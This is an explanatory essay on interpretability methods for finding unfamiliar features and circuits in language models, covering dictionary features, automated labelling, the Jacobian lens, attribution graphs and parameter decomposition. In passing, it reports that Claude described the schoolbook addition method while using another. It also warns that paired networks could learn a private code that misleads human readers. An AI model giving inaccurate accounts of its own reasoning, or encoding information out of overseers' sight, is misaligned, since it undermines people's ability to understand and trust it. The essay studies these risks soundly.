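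Researchers compare features with random directions because any large change to a model's activations disturbs the model. Suppose a researcher changes a feature and 99 random directions by the same amount, and the feature has the largest effect. If the feature were no different from the random directions, this would happen 1% of the time. But dictionaries are large, and among 10,000 features that are no different from random directions, about 100 would pass. If the researcher then tests those 100 on new texts, against new random directions, only about one should pass again. The researcher also has to measure the same outcome each time, since anyone who checks enough outcomes will find one that changed.

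To ablate a feature, the researcher also has to decide which value represents its absence. Pierucci's team warns that zero isn't always the right choice. For example, setting both coordinates of one of the number circles to zero moves the representation to the centre, which doesn't correspond to any number. An average value, or a value from a matched text, may be a fairer replacement.

To weigh the evidence, they suggest a Bayes factor, $P(D \mid H_1)/P(D \mid H_0)$, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data $D$ from the interventions. Under $H_0$, the changes come only from context and general disturbance, while $H_1$ adds an effect specific to the feature. A large ratio supports a specific effect, but the size of the effect needs a separate estimate.

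The next step is to study the feature's geometry, which can reveal a lot even if the feature has no name. A researcher can measure how many dimensions a structure needs, which other features lie close to it, how many layers it lasts for, and what shape it forms, such as a line or a circle. They can also look for an operation $T$ that combines two representations into a third, $T(\xi_1, \xi_2) \approx \xi_3$, and check that it still works in new contexts. On a number circle, the operation is adding angles. Someone who had never heard of numbers could in principle discover this rule from the activations alone, and it would be a strong hint about what the circle is for.

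Testing a feature's effects before naming it helps researchers avoid listing concepts that the model barely uses. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others on formal languages, in which dictionary features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

### How programs label features

Nobody can read the top passages for millions of features, so researchers use language models for most of the labeling. The method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), is typical. For each feature, a language model is given ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and writes a short label for what the activating phrases have in common.

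The label then needs a score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to get one:

- In simulation scoring, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations.
- In detection scoring, the model gets whole passages and has to pick out those that activate the feature.
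- In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the model has to decide whether the marks are on tokens that really activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation. Researchers often summarise the results of both as the probability that the judging model ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

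A feature's label can score well even if it misses what is unfamiliar about the feature. For example, a labeller might give the label "legal text" to a feature that responds to a peculiar kind of legal exception. If the false examples (passages that don't activate the feature) are random passages from the internet, this label will get nearly full marks, because hardly any of them will be about law. It would fail if the false examples were other legal passages. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) note in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that a generic description can separate the strongest examples from random ones, while a narrow description can miss passages where the feature is moderately active. They add that there is no consensus on how best to choose the examples.

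A low score is just as ambiguous. The labeller is a language model trained on human writing, and it must describe the concept in a short phrase in a human language. It may fail because the concept is strange, because ten examples weren't enough, or because it missed a phrase that would have fit.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) show how ordinary these failures can be in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They repeated parts of Templeton's work on Llama-3.1-8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled as mentions of coffee was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's answer about its favourite drink to coffee.

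But a feature in layer 29, also labelled as references to coffee, was active on "coffin" too. When the researchers turned the feature far down and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". Another feature, labelled with the word "Morocco", responded to words containing "mor" in general. Ronge's team picked these examples to illustrate problems, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels fail. They do show that a feature that looks mysterious under its official label can have a simple explanation, in this case spelling.

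### When nobody can name a feature

If a feature has passed the causal tests but still scores badly after a third attempt at a label, researchers need to rule out several ordinary explanations before calling it unfamiliar.

It may be a mixture. One of the features that Ronge and colleagues examined had a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was also active on photographic exposure. To check for a mixture, sort the activating passages into groups and describe each group separately. If every group has an ordinary description, and together they predict when the feature is active, the dictionary has probably bundled several familiar concepts into one entry. A larger dictionary may separate them. (The exposure feature may be simpler still, since it seems to respond to the word "exposure" in any sense.)

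The opposite problem is that the dictionary has split one concept badly. A dictionary that cuts a circle of numbers into arcs might contain a feature for numbers ending in 3, 4 or 5, which looks arbitrary on its own. Or a feature for animals might not respond to dogs because a separate feature covers them. Researchers can group such a feature with others that have similar directions or related contexts, and look at the shape they form. If changing the whole group has a cleaner effect than changing one member, the group is the better unit.

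Many features that lack a short name are easy to describe at length. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) list several that they found in Claude. One responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another to the loop variable in code that counts down. Neither has a name, but anyone who has seen a citation can understand the first. So the labeller should be able to write a paragraph instead of a phrase. The scoring then has to use passages that the labeller hasn't seen, because a labeller with enough space could just list the passages it was shown.

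A feature that passes all these checks is a real candidate. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one that is active on a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late branch that changes what a program does, and a picture in which the most striking object turns out to be part of the background. The description "an expectation that is later revised" fits all five. But it would also fit most jokes, so if the feature were not active on jokes, the description would be too broad.

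The next step would be to add conditions to the description. If "a revised expectation, where the earlier parts have to be reinterpreted" predicted when the feature activates on new texts, then people could describe the feature after all, but only at length. If each new condition fixed some cases and broke others, while the feature stayed stable and kept its effects, it would be reasonable to conclude that the feature doesn't match any concept that the people describing it have. A musician or a lawyer might still recognize something that a programmer had missed, so the last attempts should involve specialists from every field that the activating passages come from.

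### Unknown to the researcher or unknown to people

Peng and colleagues make a good argument about something other than searching for unfamiliar features, although their paper's title seems to recommend sparse autoencoders for that purpose.

By 2025, sparse autoencoders had done badly in several large tests. One test included 113 tasks that involved detecting a concept in a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B did no better across these tasks than classifiers that used the model's raw activations. In another test, with 500 concepts, prompting a language model worked better than using an autoencoder, both for detecting a concept and for getting a model to write about it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give the method lower priority.

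Peng's team points out that in all these tests somebody chose the concept beforehand. A dictionary helps little in such tests, because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and there are many other ways to look for a concept you can already name. A dictionary is useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, because it can produce a list of them. For example, researchers have used autoencoders to find which properties of a headline predict how many people engage with it. The dictionaries in such studies contain entries like "economic inequality", "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn".

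These concepts were unknown only in that the researchers hadn't thought to look for them; people already understand them. Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in natural language, so anything they count as a discovery can be described in words.

Jiang and colleagues also found surprising facts about models that can be stated in plain English. They used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on Llama 3.3 70B, to compare how different models answer the same questions. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than other leading models, and certain specially formatted maths problems made the model Tulu 3 add "I hope it is correct".

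Their method could hardly have found a property that nobody can put into words. It first counts how often each feature is active in each model's answers, which requires no words. But one language model then turns the labels of the most distinctive features into hypotheses, and another checks each hypothesis against the answers. Such a property would be lost at both of these later steps. Anyone looking for unfamiliar concepts could keep the counting step and then collect the features that differ strongly between models but whose hypotheses fail the check. Most of these features would turn out to have bad labels, a problem Jiang's team expected when it relabelled the top 200 features before using them.

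It is harder to show that a concept is unknown to people in general, because that requires a record of what people know. For chess, recorded human games serve this purpose, and Schut's team filtered AlphaZero's concepts for novelty by comparing them with such games. Nobody has an equivalent record for everything a language model might represent.

### What a model can put into words

Two recent tools measure something that sounds close to familiarity, namely whether a representation is verbalizable. The first is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

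$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream at the end of the model, at the same token or a later one. The derivative (a Jacobian) is a table of how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the earlier stream increases slightly. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of this table over token positions and a thousand prompts.

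To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. An activation can affect the next word in a particular text for many reasons, and averaging leaves its general tendency to make the model say certain words, such as "spider".

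Zhou's team used a simpler version to study addition in GPT-2-XL, multiplying each layer's output by $W_U$ directly. This works well in late layers but tends to give nonsense in earlier ones. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two methods on Google's Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The simpler version begins to show "spider" after layer 26 of 34, while the Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24.

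These words can affect the model's answer. Gurnee's team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the lens's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens direction, $v_t$. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all activations that are a sum of a few of these directions,

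$$\sum_{t \in S} a_t v_t, \qquad a_t \ge 0,$$

where the set $S$ usually has at most 25 tokens. Some limit is necessary because there are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of them one could build almost anything. They chose 25 because, at a typical position in the middle layers, adding further lens directions improved the fit no more than adding random ones.

The J-space part of an activation was small, never explaining more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* notes that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or contains 10% of its information. *J-Space* also measured the share of features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that line up with the J-space. Excluding features that merely trigger the next word, this share peaked at about 15%.

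### Why unspoken doesn't mean unfamiliar

A simple experiment shows why we can't conclude that the other 85% of features are concepts without words, and therefore unfamiliar.

Gurnee's team gave the model passages with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to continue them. The model had to track the number of characters in each line to place its own line breaks correctly. It did so, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Using the lens's directions to replace every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

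Then they asked how long the lines were. This time, numbers appeared in the lens. For one passage, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages. Both tasks require the number of characters in a line, which is a very familiar concept, but the model doesn't bring it into the J-space unless the task requires reporting it or reasoning with it.

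The same is true of grammar. A past-tense sentence shifted the output of a tense probe, with its J-space part removed, by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Most of the features Gurnee's team found outside the J-space were like this, including those for the page-range digit, the loop variable and section headings in academic papers. Similarly, people can use the subjunctive correctly without knowing what it's called.

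A feature outside the J-space isn't necessarily unfamiliar, because the model's representations of even ordinary concepts, such as elephants, lie mostly outside it. The team made a direction for each of many concepts by asking the model about it and averaging out what the concepts had in common. The J-space part of such a direction accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance.

Representations inside the J-space can also be unfamiliar. The lens can only show single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" as "phot", and it would show an unfamiliar concept as whichever ordinary words that concept makes more likely. Gurnee and colleagues report that they couldn't interpret the top words at some positions. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise, and they haven't counted them. Readouts that make no sense but stay the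 same across related texts would be worth collecting, because noise shouldn't be that consistent.

The lens is more useful for deciding how to study a candidate. If a feature is outside the J-space, asking the model about it probably won't help, just as Claude, when asked how it added 36 and 59, described the schoolbook method rather than the one it had used. Researchers would have to rely on interventions and examples.

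### Translating activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders avoid the limit of single words by describing activations in longer text. One network, the encoder, turns an activation into a written description, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information about the activation the description has preserved.

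This looks like a direct test of whether a feature can be described at length. It can if the description is enough to rebuild the activation accurately and a person who reads it can predict what the model will do.

The second condition matters because the two networks train together. Gurnee and colleagues worry that the network that writes the descriptions could learn to include false claims about the activation, and that the network that reads them could learn to use those claims to rebuild it. In the extreme case, the two networks would develop a private code. The second network might build exactly the right activation from "A quiet harbour at dusk", even though a person would learn nothing about the activation from that phrase. A description of an unfamiliar concept could therefore be fluent and score very well while being completely misleading.

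Gurnee's team built a variant, the oracle lens, that should be less prone to this. They first train the part that turns phrases into directions on a separate task, then freeze it so it can't adapt to the way the other part writes phrases. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in activations on average, after a rescaling that evens out the dimensions. The team says this is considerably less than natural language autoencoders achieve. Some of the phrases were very specific. For example, at the indentation before the last line of a faulty program, one named the error the program would cause.

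The remaining 69% doesn't measure what can't be said in English, because the method allowed only a handful of short phrases and much of the rest could be bookkeeping that nobody would bother to describe. Pierucci and colleagues raise a more basic problem with such tools. Even a model that had full access to its own activations and was trying to report them might only be able to list what activates a representation, what resembles it and what it does. Those facts are useful, but they may not be enough to give a person a concept they can use.

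### Good labels from random networks

The result that casts the most doubt on automated labelling comes from Heap and colleagues. They copied Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights in the copies with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on the originals and the copies, picked 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the features and score them by fuzzing.

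For the largest model the researchers tested, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. This wasn't because the scoring method gives everything a high score. The scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

A random network hasn't learned any concepts, so its features must come from somewhere else, possibly the text itself. Suppose the vector for each word is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and only a few entries of $z$ aren't zero. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of a few new directions with the same strengths $z$. An autoencoder can recover these strengths and will find features that are easy to label because they match particular words. In small experiments,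 Heap's team also found signs that random layers with a nonlinear step make activations look even sparser. They left open which explanation matters more in full-sized models.

The features in trained and random models still differed in kind. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. The gap in scores was also larger for the smaller Pythia models, and earlier work had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer. In chess-playing models, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that a dictionary has found learned computations.

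This result is less of a problem for a search that starts with interventions, because such a search doesn't rely on label scores to show that the model uses a feature. The random copy is still a valuable control. A team could run its whole search on one, from the dictionary to the causal tests, and count the candidates that survive. If the search found 40 nameless features with stable effects in the random network and 45 in the trained one, those counts would be weak evidence that the trained network had learned unfamiliar features.

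### Unstable dictionaries and missing activity

Paulo and Belrose reported another problem in the title of a 2025 paper that Heap and colleagues cite, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. This is to be expected if an autoencoder's dictionary of features divides things up in a partly arbitrary way. For example, a circle of twelve months can be cut into four equal arcs starting with January, February or March, and training may not favor one cut over another.

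Keeping only the features that recur removes many of these accidents, but it can also remove parts of a real structure. The arcs for the months, for example, might all differ across seeds even though they made up the same circle in every dictionary. So the comparison should include groups of features and the space they cover, as well as single directions. Recurrence also doesn't show whether a feature is familiar to people. As Pierucci's team notes, two separately trained models could learn the same distinction even if people have no concept for it.

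The dictionary also leaves out some of the variation in the activations, up to 35% in Templeton's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can also measure this loss by running the model on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the real activations. They then compare how much worse its predictions become with how much worse they become when the activations are set to zero. This measure gives more weight to whatever matters for predicting text, but a feature that matters only in rare situations would barely affect the average.

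The missing part may be mostly noise, but we can't assume it's unimportant just because it's smaller. A small share of the variation can have most of the effect on what a model says. When Gurnee's team swapped only the J-space part of a concept's direction, which was 6% to 7% of its variance, the model named the new concept among its top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the other 93% or so, with a change of the same size, did so only 5% of the time.

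A search that finds no unfamiliar features has covered only the part of the activations that its dictionary can reconstruct. Larger dictionaries may capture more of the rest, and so may methods that look for curved shapes instead of single directions.

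## Searching for unfamiliar circuits

Even a dictionary that correctly labeled every feature wouldn't show which methods a model uses. When Claude adds 36 and 59, its features represent ordinary things, such as a last digit of 6 or a sum of about 92, but it combines them along two parallel paths, which isn't how schools teach addition. When Llama adds six months to August, it uses an ordinary method, although it represents the numbers on circles, which is strange. Someone who saw only the features might therefore mistake Claude's method for an ordinary one and Llama's for an exotic one.

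There are still good reasons to start with features. They take less work to find, and people describe circuits in terms of them, so a path from A to B means little to someone who doesn't know what A and B are. If a model had a concept that nobody could grasp, people's explanation of every circuit that used it would be incomplete.

Knowing the circuit can correct a feature's label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a feature in Claude that seemed, from the texts that activated it, to represent sums ending in 5. When they looked at its activity across all sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The feature was an intermediate step in computing the last digit of the answer.

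### Attribution graphs

Ameisen's team found this while developing attribution graphs, which trace a computation through a more readable copy of the model that uses transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activation it receives, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few features, so it can replace the MLP.

In the version that the team used, a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

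$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the directions they write at layer $\ell$. As with an autoencoder, training reduces the prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

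The team then makes a graph in five steps:

1. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's features. In the 18-layer model, this copy chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.)
2. They correct the copy for one prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original. The copy now matches the original exactly on that prompt.
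3. They compute the edges. With those values fixed, the direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes between them that don't pass through another feature. If $s$ has a strength of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to $t$.
4. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. They ignore the edges' signs, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and call the resulting table $\tilde{A}$. The sum $\tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$ then gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. Keeping only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
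5. They group similar features by hand and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a simple example, in which Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contribute to "Austin" directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

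A graph can also explain why a strange-looking feature exists. Before its threshold, a transcoder feature's response to a sum $a + b$ is one term that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$, say $p(a) + q(b)$. Suppose a feature responds to every sum equal to 5, so that both $p(1) + q(4)$ and $p(2) + q(3)$ are positive. Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

$$[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0$$

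so the feature must also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, which aren't 5. A feature of this kind therefore can't detect a sum in one step. It needs an intermediate step, such as the feature for a 6 and a 9.

Ordinary neurons that apply a threshold to a weighted sum have the same limit. Llama's neurons multiply two values, so they could in principle detect a sum directly. A transcoder trained on Llama might therefore contain lookup steps that Llama itself doesn't use.

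Lindsey's team estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. The bias could be severe for unfamiliar circuits, because a graph that nobody can interpret, for whatever reason, doesn't give satisfying insight. The model may have used unfamiliar methods on some of the remaining prompts.

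Most graphs that people can't summarise probably have some more ordinary problem than an unfamiliar circuit. In one case, someone had scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node because the transcoder had failed to represent the text. A search should therefore look for graphs that have few error nodes and correctly predict the effects of interventions, but that people can't summarise. The predictions are good enough to make this worth trying. Across pairs of features, the influence of the earlier feature on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature.

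Such a search would need thousands of graphs. Anyone can now produce them for popular open models with the software Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but reading them takes much longer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the nodes, and makes a first attempt at an open-ended search for interesting graphs. Its grouping ignores each feature's layer and position and the flow of influence between features. This is a serious limitation when searching for unfamiliar routes, because familiar features connected in an unfamiliar way would get familiar labels.

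A cross-layer transcoder can also make a method look shorter than it is. For a prompt that asks which country goes with Copenhagen, a graph from ordinary one-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer graph merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it leaves out how features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the model does work that way, the graph shows the wrong method.

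### Testing algorithms that someone has thought of

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the model, rather than finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this "what-then-where". It is based on causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a model if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the model. Feucht's team used this approach to confirm Llama's sum of 14.

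The method can confirm only an algorithm that someone has already proposed, and Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has a systematic way to choose which ones to test. If researchers test counting and the school method and neither matches the model, they learn only that the model does something else.

Mathematics and computer science can supply many more candidates. For addition, there is the carry-lookahead method used in computer chips, which works out for every column at once whether it will create a carry or pass one on. There are also number systems with negative digits, in which 59 is six tens minus one and carries never travel far. For multiplication, one can add logarithms, or use a method that people once relied on with printed tables of squares:

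$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

For 7 × 5, the sum is 12 and the difference is 2, so the answer is (144 − 4)/4 = 35.

The next task is to find an experiment for which the candidate methods predict different results. For 9 × 1, the difference between the two numbers is 8. If a model uses the squares method, copying that difference into its computation of 7 × 5 should change its answer to (144 − 64)/4 = 20. A model that adds logarithms or retrieves memorized products has no such difference to copy, so there is no reason to expect 20.

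A program could generate further candidates. Many algorithms convert the inputs into another form, do something simple to them, and convert the result back, as algorithms that use logarithms or angles do. The program could combine a long list of conversions with a long list of simple operations to produce thousands of algorithms, then discard those that give wrong answers or need too many steps in a row. For example, Llama has 32 layers, so it can't add 36 to 59 by counting up by one in each layer before it answers, because that would take 36 layers.

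A larger pool of candidate algorithms makes it more likely that a wrong one will fit by chance, especially when the search can adjust which directions in the activations stand for each value. The pool should therefore include decoys, which are algorithms that give correct answers by a method nobody believes the model uses. If the decoys score nearly as well as the best candidate, the test isn't strict enough. Candidates should also pass a test on a task not used in the search, as Llama's sum did when Feucht's team copied it from month questions into plain arithmetic.

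### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts with the model's weights, so it needs neither a list of algorithms nor a dictionary of features. It assumes that a model uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one text. If so, researchers should be able to divide the weights into parts and, on any one text, remove most of them without changing the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled this approach up to a small language model, using a method they call VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition.

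VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each part measures how far its input points along the direction $V_c$ and writes that amount of $U_c$ to its output. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A separate network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. Researchers should be able to remove a part with importance 0, completely or partly, without affecting the output. A part with importance 1 has to stay. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

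$$\beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\text{remainder}}$$

- $L_{\text{random}}$ is the change in the model's predictions when the unimportant parts are weaker by random amounts.
- $L_{\text{adversarial}}$ is the same change when an algorithm chooses the amounts to do as much damage as possible.
- $L_{\text{importance}}$ keeps the number of parts needed at each token small.
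- $L_{\text{frequency}}$ penalises parts that many texts need, which discourages one part from doing several unrelated jobs.
- $L_{\text{remainder}}$ pushes the parts to add up to the original weights.

The adversarial term rules out a decomposition with one made-up part for each training text, where each part produces the right output for its text but has nothing to do with how the model works. Such a decomposition would pass a test that completely removed every part except the one for the text being tested. But leaving some of the other parts half on would spoil the output, and an adversary would quickly find a combination that does this.

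Bushnaq's team decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 parts for its 24 matrices. About 10,000 were in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. In separate runs, allowing eight times as many parts left the number in use almost unchanged, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra capacity. This is encouraging for a search, because a method that keeps dividing concepts into narrower ones will produce many odd-looking pieces that the model doesn't have.

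The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the parts marked as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversary that takes 20 steps to find a damaging combination makes the predictions somewhat less accurate, and one that takes 320 steps ruins them completely.

The team also traced how the parts work together. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts are enough to raise this to 0.895, and they work in a simple way. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and another registers that a pronoun is likely after "lost". But when an adversary may switch the other parts on and off, the probability falls below 0.0005. A graph with 150 parts withstands the adversary much better, and the team didn't try to understand all of them. If this model has an unfamiliar way of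 choosing pronouns, it is more likely to involve the other 144 parts than these six.

A second graph, for closing an angle bracket, contains a feature that is active on short stretches of text, apparently between an opening mark and a closing one, but the team couldn't tell which marks. The feature might look like evidence of an unfamiliar concept if it appeared only in a list, but in the graph it helps to close a bracket, so we can make a good guess about its purpose.

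VPD assumes that mechanisms are simple and that each text needs few of them, though Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a part is. If a model's method used thousands of weights slightly on every text, VPD would probably not separate it into a neat set of parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every search for explanations contains some human theory, and that even sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions and are rarely active.

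### Deciding whether a circuit is unfamiliar

Once researchers have traced a circuit, they need to compare it with the methods people use. A list of those methods can come from textbooks and from psychologists such as Neth and Payne. For 36 + 59, it might begin like this:

| Method | Values along the way | A plausible slip |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 15, a carried 1, 9 tens | 85, from forgetting to carry |
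| Rounding | 60, then 96 | 97, from adding the 1 instead of subtracting it |
| Counting up in tens | 46, 56, 66, 76, 86 | 85, from missing a ten |
| Claude's two paths | about 92, last digit 5 | 85 or 105, from a poor estimate |

Every method in the table gives 95, so the intermediate values are the best evidence of which method a model uses. If it uses the school method, it should represent the carried 1, and removing that representation should lower the answer by ten. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose steps match the model's.

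A single mistake is weak evidence of which method a model uses, since the wrong answer 85 fits three of the four. A pattern of mistakes is more useful. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded from such a pattern that GPT-J wasn't simply forgetting to carry.

When a model makes few mistakes, researchers can induce them. Ameisen's team reversed the features for a last digit of 6 while Claude was adding 36 and 59, and it confidently answered 98. It would get 98 if it kept the tens digit of the correct answer, 95, and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Claude answered 91. The traced circuit therefore predicts the errors only approximately.

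The model's own description provides the weakest of the three comparisons. Claude described the school method after using another one, so its description was wrong, but the method it used could still have been a familiar one, such as rounding. Even a description that matches the traced circuit could do so by coincidence. It makes more sense to treat the description as another candidate and test it like the rest.

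Researchers could reasonably flag a circuit as unfamiliar if no method on the list predicts its intermediate values, the circuit predicts the model's errors better than those methods do, and both results hold for new questions. They should apply this rule to each step separately, because Llama's plan for months would pass as ordinary while its addition step would be flagged. Specialists would then need to check anything flagged, because a method missing from the list may still be in a textbook.

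### When several circuits fit

This rule assumes that researchers can tell which circuit a model uses. Méloux and colleagues tested the assumption on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

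They found many subsets of the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several consistent ways to interpret a single subset. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network. Each algorithm passed every intervention test in several places.

If a familiar algorithm and an unfamiliar one could both pass every test, researchers couldn't tell which kind the model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has only one ideal explanation, but even if they're right, researchers would still need a test to identify that explanation.

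*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested pretrained models on questions with a hidden step. For example, the answer to one question is Scar, but reaching it requires first identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question, "Who is the main character?" In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) to the final one.

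Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 lower-confidence cases but only 4 of the 13 higher-confidence ones. However, he chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results.

These findings are much less worrying than the ones from the tiny networks, where different algorithms passed the same tests. Two groups of neurons that both push the model towards Simba could be duplicate parts of a single method.

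Yavuz also describes a circuit that looks real but may have nothing to do with the question the model is answering. In a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital changed nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Researchers who only zeroed the neurons might have concluded that these neurons help recall capitals.

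One reply to the problem of competing explanations, suggested by Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation may not need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. That is enough for engineering, but two explanations can be equally useful even when only one of them describes a method that people use.

A better reply is to make the tests harder. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so two algorithms have few chances to differ. Addition of two-digit numbers has thousands, though a larger network also has more places where a wrong algorithm might fit. VPD's adversary is another harder test, and the six-part account of "her" failed it after passing simpler tests. Until such tests are routine, researchers should flag a circuit only after the familiar algorithms have failed, even if an unfamiliar one has passed.

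### Attention and new prompts

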